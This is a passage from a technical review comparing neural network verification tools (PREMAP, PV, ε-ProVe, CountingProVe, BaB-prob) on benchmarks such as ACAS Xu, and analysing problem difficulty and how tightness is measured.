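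PREMAP stops when it reaches its coverage target, so most of the coverage figures are close to the targets, and the number of polytopes and the time are more informative. The exact method took about 53 minutes per parking lot and 106 minutes per VCAS network, so accepting 90% coverage saved a great deal of time. For Cartpole, the number of polytopes grows roughly in line with the target, but for Dubins Rejoin it rises steeply as the target approaches 100%.

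*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced Invprop, an over-approximation algorithm that uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network. Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with this algorithm. Invprop was slightly faster and tighter on the parking over-approximation. On Dubins Rejoin, a version of Invprop extended to under-approximation covered 44.1% with 295 polytopes in six minutes, while PREMAP covered 76.5% with 20 polytopes in 13 seconds. This comparison evidently used an easier input set than the widest box, where PREMAP needed 677 polytopes for similar coverage.

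On the MNIST classifier, PREMAP covered the whole perturbation set with two polytopes in three seconds when every pixel could change by 0.06. At 0.08, it needed 290 polytopes and 218 seconds to reach 75% coverage. Much of this performance comes from Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights that make the bounds for the rest of the network reflect each neuron cut. At 0.09, coverage was 75.1% with the multipliers and 16.5% without them.

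When the pixels in a patch could take any value, PREMAP's performance fell abruptly as the patch grew. For a 7 × 7 patch in a corner of the image, it covered 86.1% of the preimage with seven polytopes. For an 8 × 7 patch there, it covered 21.4% with 954 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues give one result per setting, so the figures don't show how much coverage varies between images.

They also had to change the target for some patches. With a 10 × 10 patch at the centre, the entire input set already counted as an over-approximation with coverage below 125%, so a program could have met the original target without doing any work. They tightened the target to 110%. Coverage below 125% for the entire input set also implies that the classifier was right on at least 80% of it, since 1/1.25 is 0.8.

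PREMAP2 extends the approach to convolutional networks, which have many more neurons to split. Björklund and colleagues report that it runs at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. On non-trivial patch attacks, it finishes within the time limit three times as often.

### How PV tightens its bounds

PV works only with boxes, so it doesn't need to estimate volumes. In each round, it takes the undecided boxes with the largest probability and uses CROWN to bound the network's output on them. Each box that this settles tightens the lower or upper bound on the probability. PV splits the remaining boxes and returns the pieces to the queue.

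Suppose PV is bounding the probability that a network violates a property. It has proved that boxes containing 5% of the probability violate the property and that boxes containing 55% are safe, so the violation rate is between 5% and 45%. If PV proves that another box containing 10% of the probability is safe, the upper bound falls to 35%.

PV can handle any input distribution, uniform or not, that has a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Many common distributions have one. For correlated normal inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

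PV can also combine several probabilities. One fairness criterion, demographic parity, requires the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least, say, 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. Suppose PV bounds the first rate between 40% and 44% and the second between 48% and 52%. The ratio could then be anything from 0.40/0.52 = 0.77 to 0.44/0.48 = 0.92, so these bounds don't show whether the network passes. If further splitting narrows the rates to 42–43% and 49–50%, the ratio is at least 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 and the network passes.

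Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge on the true probability, provided that an output has zero probability of falling exactly on the border of the condition and the splitting rule keeps returning to every input dimension. The rule used in their experiments, which picks the cut with the greatest estimated improvement, does not meet the second requirement. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side does, and it performed about as well. The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes, even for this variant. The bounds are also slightly less certain in practice because the implementation does not account for floating-point rounding errors.

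### PV against earlier tools

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier, also divides the inputs into boxes but finds them with a slow logical solver. The FairSquare benchmark tests whether networks that predict income treat men and women fairly. The networks have two or three inputs and only one or two hidden neurons. On the instances that both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV also solved four instances that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes.

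Boetius and colleagues compared PV with SpaceScanner on the robustness of ACAS Xu network 1_1. For each of 25 reference inputs, they let two of the five input variables vary by up to 5% of their range and bounded the probability of each of the five advisories. PV took 21 seconds on average over these 125 problems, and 209 seconds at most. SpaceScanner's developers had reported an average of 33 minutes on better hardware.

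That is a ratio of about 94, but the two tools did not solve identical problems. SpaceScanner's code is not public, so Boetius and colleagues relied on its published times. They also drew their own reference inputs at random, because the ACAS Xu training data is not public either. The gap is still large enough that PV is very probably faster. However, the result covers a space with only two free inputs, and the FairSquare networks are even smaller. Boetius and colleagues created a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to find PV's limits.

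Property 2 of ACAS Xu allows a direct comparison with sampling, because ε-ProVe gives an upper bound on the violation rate with 99.9% confidence.

| Network | Exact rate | ε-ProVe: upper bound | PV after 10 s | PV after 1 min | PV after 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 3.61% (65 s) | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 0.73% (20 s) | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
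| 5_8 | 2.20% | 4.52% (57 s) | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

On 4_3 and 5_8, PV reached a tighter bound in ten seconds than ε-ProVe did in about a minute, and PV's bound is certain. On 4_9, where violations are rarest, ε-ProVe did much better, and even after an hour PV's interval was wider than the violation rate. PV produced a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases, but its certainty usually required more time or a looser bound.

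### Where boxes stop working

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, tested PV on problems with many more inputs. They added small random noise to an input and asked whether the network would keep its answer with at least 95% probability. Each tool had two minutes per instance. PV settled 92% of the instances from ACAS Xu (five inputs), 42% from safeNLP (30 inputs) and 7% from CIFAR-100 (3,072 inputs).

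Their own method, BaB-prob, splits on neurons. Its better version settled 48%, 99.8% and 57% of the same instances, fewer than PV on ACAS Xu but far more on the other two. Even PROVEN, an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits, settled 49% on CIFAR-100. PV can count a box only when its bounds decide the whole box, and a few cuts hardly shrink a box with 3,072 dimensions. PROVEN, like PREMAP, can count the part of the input set that lies on the side of a slanted plane where the result is certain.

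The tradeoff is that BaB-prob's answers are less certain than PV's. Its neuron cuts leave slanted regions whose probability is slow to compute exactly, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by sampling. Their proof that the algorithm is sound and complete assumes exact probabilities. With sampling, the answers in nearly all the experiments hold with more than 99.99% confidence rather than with certainty.

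### Certainty or bounded error

Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable to confidence intervals where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in education, medicine, and autonomous driving and flight. Björklund and colleagues argue similarly for under-approximations, because every input in an under-approximation satisfies the requirement.

Marzari and colleagues answer that requiring soundness stops methods from scaling, because the exact problem is #P-hard. They would accept a tiny, bounded error in return for information about networks that sound methods cannot handle. They also prefer boxes to general polytopes because people can read a box as a list of ranges. Finally, they object that PREMAP has no theoretical bound on coverage and has to check it by sampling during the run.

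That last objection applies to both approaches in practice, because RF-ProVe also measures its coverage by sampling and its experiments did not meet the conditions of its coverage theorem. The real difference is that PREMAP's listed regions should contain no wrong inputs, while RF-ProVe's may contain up to 0.5%.

The argument from hardness is stronger, but it mainly concerns coverage. Soundness alone is easy, since an empty list is sound. On a hard problem, a sound method returns a list that is too short, which a user can discover by testing a few thousand random inputs. A sampling method may return a fuller list that includes a few wrong inputs, and the user can't tell which ones they are.

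This matters most when later reasoning relies on the whole region. For example, a proof that an aircraft never enters a danger zone may need every input in a region to lead to the same advisory, and a single exception invalidates the proof. An impurity of 0.3% does little harm when the list only supplies training examples, and an engineer who wants to check a single input can run the network on it.

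Users can also combine the approaches by sampling to find candidate boxes and then running a sound verifier on each one. When Marzari and colleagues checked 252 of ε-ProVe's boxes with an exact counter, only two failed, and a user could have split or discarded those. On larger networks, the running time would depend on how quickly the verifier could check each box. Marzari and colleagues list such hybrid methods as future work.

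## What makes a verification problem large

The running time of a method that splits the input set is roughly the number of pieces it examines times the time per piece. The number of parameters mostly affects the time per piece, because a bigger network takes longer to run and to bound. The number of pieces depends on how many inputs may vary, how far each may vary, how many neurons could be either active or inactive, and how fragmented the safe set is. A method can scale well with one of these quantities and badly with another.

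### Parameters and free inputs

The effective input dimension is the number of inputs that may vary in an instance. Ladner and colleagues list it with the parameter count for the benchmarks in the 2026 competition. The table below shows eight of these benchmarks in order of parameter count, along with the share of instances solved by PyRAT, which finished third overall.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective inputs | Solved by PyRAT |
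|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 6 | 10% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 97% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| ViT (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 60% |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 90% |
| VGGNet16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,000 | 83% |

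PyRAT did worst on the smallest network and solved most instances of the largest. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the average time limit was 27 seconds on LSNC-ReLU and 20 minutes on VGGNet16, and ViT and CIFAR-100 had been filtered to remove easy instances. Even so, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

The TLL networks show that a parameter count can be a misleading measure of a problem's size. A two-level lattice network combines a set of linear functions by taking minima and maxima. The largest networks in the benchmark use 64 such functions. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, rewrote the networks as ordinary fully connected layers so that general tools could read them, which left many of the weights at zero. The 67 million parameters therefore describe a function of two inputs built from 64 linear functions. Five tools solved all 32 instances.

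The cGAN networks are instead large because they produce and process a picture internally. A generator turns a distance and four noise values into a picture of a vehicle, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The picture has up to 64 × 64 pixels, but only the generator's five inputs are free.

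MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, takes the opposite approach. Its property concerns a camera that moves along or turns about one axis, so a single number describes the change. The encoding, however, lets each of the 5,376 pixel values vary independently within the range it takes during the movement. The resulting box contains many images that no camera movement would produce. An image task can thus have a handful of free inputs or several thousand, depending on the encoding.

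The published dimensions also need checking against the descriptions of the properties:

- For VGGNet16, the figure of 150,000 is a maximum. The properties range from a change to a single pixel to a change to all 150,528 pixel values.
- For Collins RUL, which predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, the listed dimension is 400 to 800. The robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs vary.
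- For the distribution-shift benchmark, the listed dimension is 792. The property fixes an image of 784 pixels, which apparently leaves eight free inputs.
- For Yolo, an object detector, the listed range of 1 to 308 is the same as for an unrelated benchmark and is probably a copying error. The network takes images with 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values.

A claim that a tool verified a network with 138 million parameters and 150,000 inputs could be based partly on instances in which very few pixels change.

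### Why input splitting depends on the number of inputs

Cutting each input's range into eight equal parts takes three halvings per input and produces 8^d boxes for d inputs. That is 64 boxes for two inputs, 32,768 for five, and about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 22. A method rarely needs the complete grid, but if the border between safe and unsafe regions depends on every input, the method can't settle most boxes until it has cut every input's range.

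ε-ProVe's coverage guarantee of ((k − 2)/k)^d has the same weakness. Here k compares the width of the safe region's pieces with that of the smallest allowed box. These boxes form a grid, and a piece that does not line up with the grid can lose a strip one box wide at each end. With k = 10, the piece keeps at least 80% of its width along each input, and so at least 0.8^d of its volume.

| Inputs | Guaranteed coverage at k = 10 | k needed for 90% coverage | Halvings needed for that k | Box diagonal left after 18 halvings |
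|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 39 | 12 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 96 | 35 | 9% |
| 22 | 0.007 | 419 | 198 | 62% |
| 784 | about 10⁻⁷⁶ | about 14,900 | 10,976 | 99% |

The fourth column assumes the easiest case, in which the safe region fills the whole input set. For five inputs, the smallest box must then be at most 1/96 as wide as the input set. Halving each input seven times achieves this with 35 successive cuts in total, and a smaller safe region would need more.

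Marzari and colleagues allowed 18 cuts. With five inputs, spreading the cuts evenly halves each input's range three or four times and shrinks the diagonal of a box to 9% of its original length. With 22 inputs, at least four remain uncut in every box. With 784 inputs, at least 766 remain uncut, and the diagonal of the smallest box is almost as long as the original.

The theorem gives no coverage guarantee unless k is at least 3, which means that every input must be halved at least twice. Eighteen cuts can halve at most nine inputs twice, so at these settings the theorem would guarantee nothing for the mapless navigation networks, which have 22 inputs, even if its other conditions held.

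A verifier can do better than the worst case, however. On the two navigation networks with violations, the regions that ε-ProVe listed as safe had a total size within about 5% of a sampling estimate. ε-ProVe uses samples to choose its cuts instead of spreading them evenly, so it can ignore inputs that hardly affect the property. A robot's choice of action in front of an obstacle may depend mainly on a few of its 22 inputs, which would explain the result.

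SobolBox, a competition entrant by Sarthak Das, provides some evidence of how well sampling works with more inputs. It searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs by sampling and local optimisation, and answers "safe" if the range it finds contains no violation. Das describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 safe instances, 203 of them from benchmarks with five inputs or fewer. On five other benchmarks, with listed dimensions of 22 or more, α,β-CROWN proved 682 instances safe and SobolBox received credit for one.

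Time limits explain part of this gap. SobolBox took more than a minute for a typical safe answer on ACAS Xu, but safeNLP, which supplied 418 of the 682 instances, allows only 20 seconds. SobolBox's failure on the remaining benchmarks is hard to attribute to time alone, since their average limits ranged from about three and a half to ten minutes.

### MiniACSIncome: adding one variable at a time

Boetius and colleagues designed MiniACSIncome to show how PV's running time changes with the number of input variables. The networks use United States census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the property to verify is demographic parity between the sexes. The benchmark has eight versions. The smallest has one input variable, sex, and each later version adds another, such as age, education or weekly working hours. In the main test, the network for every version has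 ten hidden neurons.

All the variables are discrete, so a program can also solve the problem by running the network on every combination of values. There are 2 combinations with one variable, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Between four variables and eight, each added variable multiplies the count by about 16 on average.

Checking every combination was faster than PV for up to three variables, because the computer could process all the combinations in one batch. PV was faster with four or more. It solved the seven-variable version in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight variables.

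The test nearly isolates the effect of the number of inputs, but Boetius and colleagues had to train a new network for each version, which also changed the border between favourable and unfavourable predictions. The variables also differ in how many values they can take. A binary variable doubles the number of combinations, while age multiplies it by several dozen, so the limit of seven variables would not carry over to another dataset.

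A second test kept four variables and changed the network's size. Boetius and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 neurons and networks with up to ten layers of ten neurons each. They were surprised that PV's running time hardly changed. They point out that the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated. The result shows that extra neurons need not make counting harder, but it leaves open whether PV can handle a large network whose task requires its size.

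### How far each input may vary

The MetaRoom and cersyve benchmarks show how much the width of the input ranges can matter. The MetaRoom networks have 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 free inputs, but the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The networks in cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates, have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, but a certificate must hold over the entire set of states.

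Vanderbilt University's n2v proved 91 of the 93 MetaRoom instances that any tool could prove safe, but none of the six safe cersyve instances. NNV, an older tool from the same group, proved 92 on MetaRoom and one on cersyve. The comparison is imperfect because the average time limit was about three and a half minutes for MetaRoom and a minute and a half for cersyve, and the two properties are of different kinds. Still, these tools clearly found it easier to verify MetaRoom, which has a huge number of inputs that each vary over a tiny range.

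Volume, a natural measure of an input set's size, is nearly useless for comparing sets with different numbers of inputs. In the ViT benchmark, each of 3,072 pixel values may change by 1/255 in either direction. The resulting box fills about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 instances. Volume is more informative when the network and the free inputs stay the same and only the permitted change grows, as in the digit experiments with PREMAP.

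### Undecided neurons

The ranges matter for methods that split on neurons because they determine how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning that their weighted sum could have either sign. As *Learning to Split* explains, a verifier never needs to branch on a ReLU if bounds show that its weighted sum keeps the same sign over the whole input set.

Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network can be active or inactive, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. If bounds fix the state of all but 20 neurons, about a million combinations remain. The number of undecided neurons can vary between properties of the same network, because each property covers a different set of inputs. For example, a neuron's sum may range from −1 to 3 on one input set, which leaves its state undecided, but from 1 to 3 on a smaller set, where the neuron is always active. This probably explains why tools can handle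 VGGNet16 when only a few pixels change.

ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, increases the number of undecided neurons without changing what the network computes. A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the sum z at a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active, so its output is exactly z. The same value can also be written as

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

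Both z − 2 and 2 − z range from −1 to 1, so this version has two undecided neurons where the original had one settled neuron. A verifier that bounds each ReLU between straight lines, with lower lines of slope one half, can now conclude only that the result is between z − 0.5 and z + 0.5. It must tighten its bounds or split to prove what was obvious before.

The 2026 benchmark contains 120 instances, some original and some modified. Li and Nguyen took the originals from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, and gave the modified versions a time limit three times as long. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT solved 108, and PyRAT solved 94. These totals combine both kinds of instance, so they do not measure how much harder the modification made the problems.

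Such pairs would be a useful test for approximate verifiers. Both networks in a pair have the same violation rate and the same safe regions, so a correct exact count must be the same for both. ε-ProVe uses only a network's outputs, so it should perform identically on both, apart from rounding errors and slightly slower evaluation. PV and PREMAP rely on linear bounds, which the extra undecided neurons loosen, so they might need more boxes or polytopes to describe the same set. A sampling method's advantage on the harder network would then come entirely from the way the network is written.

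### Fragmentation of the safe set

A safe set that consists of many pieces or has a jagged border can be much harder to enumerate than a single block of the same total size. ε-ProVe's results on property 2 of ACAS Xu show this, since all the networks have the same architecture and input set.

| Network | Violation rate (sampling estimate) | Boxes listed as safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_5 | 1.81% | 2,227 | 23.6 s |
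| 2_8 | 1.94% | 1,101 | 9.0 s |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 601 | 4.3 s |
| 5_4 | 0.87% | 2,875 | 21.6 s |

Networks 2_5 and 2_8 have almost the same violation rate, but ε-ProVe listed twice as many boxes for 2_5 and took more than twice as long. Network 5_4 has less than half the violations of 2_8 and needed the most boxes of all the networks tested.

Fragmentation can affect the number of safe boxes more than the number of inputs does. ε-ProVe returned 545 and 845 safe boxes for the two failing navigation networks, which have 22 inputs, compared with 2,462 for ACAS Xu network 2_1. The navigation networks still took longer, at 61 and 76 seconds compared with 27, so fewer boxes do not always mean a shorter run time.

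The number of boxes is an imperfect measure of fragmentation because it also depends on the method. A single polytope can follow a straight border that is slanted relative to the axes, while boxes have to approximate it with steps. The number of boxes also varies greatly with the cutting rule. Comparing the fragmentation of different networks is therefore meaningful only if the method and its settings stay the same.

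Users rarely know how fragmented a safe set is until they start enumerating it. They can read the number of parameters and inputs from the network file and the ranges from the property, and a quick bound calculation shows how many neurons are undecided. ε-ProVe's coverage theorem depends on fragmentation through k, so users cannot calculate the guaranteed coverage before they know the shape of the set that the method is supposed to find.

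### The effect of training

Networks with the same architecture can differ in how easy they are to verify, because training determines their weights. To reflect this, the CORA benchmark uses nine networks with the same architecture (seven hidden layers of 250 ReLU neurons), one for each combination of three image collections and three training methods. Standard training uses individual images. Interval-bound training applies interval arithmetic to a small box around each image and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. Set-based training also passes sets through the network, but encloses them in zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that usually fit more tightly than boxes.

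The last two methods are meant to make the network more robust and easier to verify. The best tools solved 152 of the benchmark's 180 instances, but the published totals combine all nine networks, so they don't show how much each training method helped.

The six image classifiers behind Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark provide clearer numbers. All came from MTL-IBP, a method of certified training, which optimises a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 instances within 1,000 seconds each, but this average hides large differences between the networks. The CIFAR-10 results, for 10,000 test images per network, were as follows:

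| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Images classified correctly | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

With a permitted change of 2/255, verification timed out more than twice as often on the wide network as on the standard one. Both networks were trained with the same method, so this gap reflects the width of the layers and its effect on the outcome of training. At 8/255 the gap disappears, so width alone does not determine the difficulty either.

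Comparing the two permitted changes shows the effect of training. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 quadruples the range of every pixel and multiplies the volume of the input set by 4³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁸⁵⁰. This would normally make proofs much harder for a fixed network. But Kaulen trained each network for the change it would face, and timeouts fell from 6.58% to 1.34% for the standard-width network and from 14.33% to 1.32% for the wide one.

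Part of the drop occurs because the networks trained for 8/255 misclassify more images, and an image misclassified without any change is already a counterexample. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate still fell from 7.9% to 2.3% for the standard width and from 16.8% to 2.3% for the wide network. A likely explanation is that training for larger changes pushes the network towards weights that keep its bounds tight, which also lowers its accuracy.

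The timeouts also affect which of two networks looks more robust. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved the standard network robust on 66.04% of images and the wide one on 60.28%. If every image that timed out were robust, the true figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wide network would be more robust.

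## How tightness is measured

An approximate verifier always leaves some error, and its developers call the result tight when the error is small. They measure tightness in five main ways, and the same result can look tight by one measure and loose by another.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Interval width | The upper bound on the violation rate minus the lower bound |
| Percentage distance | The reference safe rate minus the total size of the listed safe regions, divided by the reference safe rate |
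| Coverage | The share of the true safe (or target) set that the listed regions contain |
| Impurity | The share of the listed regions that does not belong to the target set |
| Number of regions | How many boxes or polytopes the method returns |

Suppose that 80% of an input set is safe. A method lists regions that fill 70% of the input set, but one of those 70 percentage points violates the property. The distance is (80 − 70)/80 = 12.5%. Coverage is 69/80 = 86.25%, so the list misses 13.75% of the safe set, and impurity is 1/70 = 1.4%. The distance is smaller than the 13.75% shortfall because the 70% includes unsafe inputs.

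### The width of CountingProVe's intervals

CountingProVe returns a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate, so the width of the interval between them is the natural measure of its accuracy. Marzari and colleagues describe their intervals for property 2 of ACAS Xu as tight. The mean width was 2.83 percentage points over 34 networks, at a stated confidence of 99%.

An interval three percentage points wide is narrow for the random networks but wide for ACAS Xu, where the enumeration paper's sampled rates for 32 failing networks range from 0.15% to 2.80%. An interval from 0% to 2.83%, chosen without running any network, would contain all 32 rates and have the same width as CountingProVe's average interval.

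The intervals also overlap too much to rank any two of the networks, since all 34 contain the value 2.4%. For example, network 2_7 has an interval from 2.35% to 5.22%, and network 4_9 has one from 0.10% to 2.61%, even though sampling puts their rates at 2.65% and 0.15%, an almost eighteenfold difference.

The lower bounds are much tighter than the upper bounds, and they are closer to the sampled rate on all 32 networks. On network 4_9, the lower bound is 0.05 points below the sampled rate and the upper bound is 2.46 points above it.

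On five networks that satisfy Property 3, CountingProVe returned upper bounds of 2.26% to 2.88% on the violation rate, although the true rate is zero. The safety margin built into its estimates accounts for 1.4 percentage points of this slack, and uneven cuts account for the rest. Marzari and colleagues present the test as a check of correctness, which CountingProVe passes because every interval contains zero.

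### How the settings change the width

The width also depends heavily on settings unrelated to the network. Marzari and colleagues varied these settings on Model_2_56, a random network with two inputs and an exact violation rate of 55.22%. Here β sets the safety margin.

| β | Repetitions | Confidence | Violations sampled per cut | Interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 99% | 1.5 million | 54.13–57.50% | 3.4 |
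| 0.1 | 70 | 99% | 1.5 million | 51.36–59.17% | 7.8 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 99% | 1.5 million | 19.39–84.35% | 65.0 |
| 0.02 | 137 | 85% | 1.5 million | 53.52–57.01% | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 350 | 99% | 500,000 | 52.59–66.36% | 13.8 |
| 0.02 | 350 | 99% | 5 million | 54.17–56.42% | 2.2 |

At 99% confidence, the interval width ranges from 3.4 to 65 points, depending on β and the number of repetitions. All of these intervals are correct, so readers cannot judge how informative an interval is from its confidence level alone.

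Accepting a lower confidence doesn't narrow CountingProVe's interval either. The interval was slightly wider at 85% than at 99%, because β sets the minimum width and the number of repetitions mainly affects the confidence. By comparison, a confidence interval based on the normal distribution is little more than half as wide at 85% as at 99%.

The interval's width also depends on how many decimal places the program rounds the inputs to. On property 2, the mean width was 64.8 points with one decimal place, 2.83 with three and 2.2 with five. Marzari and colleagues chose three as a compromise between accuracy and time. The published average of 2.83 therefore applies to one combination of settings, and a rival method may produce a narrower interval only because it had a larger computing budget.

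### ε-ProVe's distance from a reference

For ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues compared the total size of the listed safe regions with a reference safe rate. The reference was an exact count for three random networks and an estimate from a million random inputs for the others. The estimate's standard error is about 0.01 percentage points on a typical ACAS Xu network and 0.05 on the navigation networks, so sampling noise hardly affects the comparison.

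They report a mean underestimation of 1.27% over 42 tests. Recalculating the distances from the published safe rates reproduces 40 of them to within about 0.03 points. The other two do not match their own entries:

- For network 3_7, safe rates of 98.16% and 99.82% give a distance of 1.66%, but the published figure is 0.66%.
- For network 4_8, safe rates of 95.53% and 98.14% give 2.66%, but the published figure is 1.64%.

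Both look like one-digit misprints in ε-ProVe's safe rate, because the published distances would be right if the rates were 99.16% for 3_7 and 96.53% for 4_8. Networks 2_4 and 3_8 also have identical safe rates in both columns but different numbers of regions, as do 3_6 and 4_7, which may be a copying error.

The mix of tests is a larger problem for the mean than these errors. Five of the 42 tests use networks with no violations, where ε-ProVe returns the whole input set and the distance is zero. Without them, the mean is 1.44% using the published distances, or 1.49% using the published safe rates. Of the remaining 37 tests, 32 use ACAS Xu networks on property 2, so the mean mostly describes that property. On the two navigation networks that contain violations, the distances are 4.2% and 5.3%.

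Two papers report different exact safe rates for the same three random networks. The counting paper's exact violation rates imply safe rates of 79.22%, 44.78% and 31.95%, while the enumeration paper lists 79.1%, 44.46% and 31.72%. Different rounding of the inputs might explain the gap. For Model_2_56, using the counting paper's older figure as the reference would raise ε-ProVe's distance from 1.7% to 2.4%.

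### The same error measured against the violations

On ACAS Xu network 2_1, ε-ProVe listed 97.47% of the input set as safe, compared with a reference value of 99.25%. The difference is 1.78 percentage points, or 1.8% of the reference value, which seems tight.

Most people who use a list of certified safe inputs care about the inputs it leaves out. ε-ProVe left 2.53% of the input set uncertified, 3.4 times the 0.75% where violations occur. If a shield blocked every uncertified input, about 70% of the blocked area would be safe.

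The 2.53% that ε-ProVe did not list as safe includes undecided boxes as well as those on its unsafe list. Marzari and colleagues report only the size of the safe list, so the split between the two is unknown. A user who wants a bound on the violation rate has to count the undecided boxes as possibly unsafe.

Let v be the violation rate and m the share of the input set that is safe but missing from the list. If the list contains no violations, then

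distance = m / (1 − v), and overstatement of the violation rate = m / v.

The overstatement and the distance are equal when half of the input set violates the property. When v is 0.75%, the overstatement is 237% and the distance is 1.8%, a ratio of 132. The next table applies both measures to the published results.

| Network | Violation rate | Not listed as safe | Distance | Unlisted area divided by violating area |
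|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_68 | 68.28% | 68.93% | 2.0% | 1.01 |
| Navigation 3 | 44.07% | 47.05% | 5.3% | 1.07 |
| Navigation 1 | 32.41% | 35.28% | 4.2% | 1.09 |
| ACAS Xu 2_8 | 1.94% | 2.48% | 0.6% | 1.28 |
| ACAS Xu 5_2 | 1.08% | 3.41% | 2.4% | 3.16 |
| ACAS Xu 2_1 | 0.75% | 2.53% | 1.8% | 3.37 |

The navigation networks have the worst results when tightness is measured by distance. But they give much tighter bounds on the violation rate than the ACAS Xu networks do, because the unlisted area is only 7% to 9% larger than the violating area. Distance shows how much of the safe set is available for use, and the ratio of the two areas shows how dangerous the network is.

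Over all 32 failing networks on property 2, violations fill 1.47% of the input set on average, and ε-ProVe leaves 2.73% uncertified, almost twice as much. A program that always answered "100% safe" would miss the reference by 1.47 points on average, compared with 1.26 points for ε-ProVe, and would be closer than ε-ProVe on about half of the networks. Its answer would be useless, since it is not a lower bound and reports no violations. Its error is still small because the benchmark is mostly safe, which also makes a lower bound on safety look tight whatever the quality of the method.

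Impurity has the same weakness. ε-ProVe's limit of 0.5% per box amounts to about two thirds of all violations on network 2_1, but only 1% of those on the first navigation network.

The problem also affects over-approximations, because a mostly safe input set can meet the target by itself, as it did for some patches in PREMAP's digit tests. Björklund and colleagues point out that this is common with images, since most changes leave the classification unchanged. They tested patches on traffic signs with a convolutional network and a target of 110%. PREMAP and PV each reached the target in 89% of all cases, and the improved PREMAP2 in 94%. Among the cases that needed splitting, PREMAP and PV reached it in none and PREMAP2 in 50%.

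### Coverage and the number of regions

RF-ProVe's boxes may contain inputs outside the preimage, so Marzari and colleagues count only the part of the boxes inside the preimage as coverage and report impurity separately.

A method can usually raise coverage by returning more regions, so neither coverage nor the number of regions means much without the other. Suppose the safe set is the triangle below the diagonal of a square. The largest box that fits inside covers half of the triangle. Three boxes arranged as a staircase can cover 75%, and n boxes can cover at most n/(n + 1). Reaching 90% therefore takes nine boxes and 99% takes 99, while a single polytope with a slanted side covers the whole triangle.

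The last few percent of the safe set take more computation to cover as the number of inputs grows. If a method fills the set with equal boxes, it misses a strip along the border about as wide as one box. Halving the strip's width requires boxes half as wide. Because the border has one dimension fewer than the input set, following it with d inputs then takes 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is twice as many for two inputs, 16 times for five and 128 times for eight.

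The published results show the trade-off, though not this worst case. On Model_2_20, one of ε-ProVe's cutting rules produced 355 boxes and a safe rate of 78.5%, and another 678 boxes and 79.01%. The reference is 79.1%, so nearly twice as many boxes reduced the missing area from 0.6 percentage points to 0.09. The choice of cuts can matter as much as the number of boxes. On ACAS Xu network 2_1, three rules gave safe rates between 97.2% and 97.5% with 1,613, 3,540 and 2,462 boxes, and the rule that produced the most boxes did not give the highest safe rate.

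Marzari and colleagues compared three approximate methods by both measures in the RF-ProVe paper:

| Test | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 regions, 90.8% | 122 regions, 90.5% | 15 regions, 90.5% |
| Cartpole | 66 regions, 75.5% | 72 regions, 76.5% | 22 regions, 76.8% |
| Lunar Lander | 97 regions, 75.1% | 440 regions, 76.5% | 42 regions, 75.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1,002 regions, 78.7% | 4,929 regions, 85.0% | 136 regions, 90.1% |

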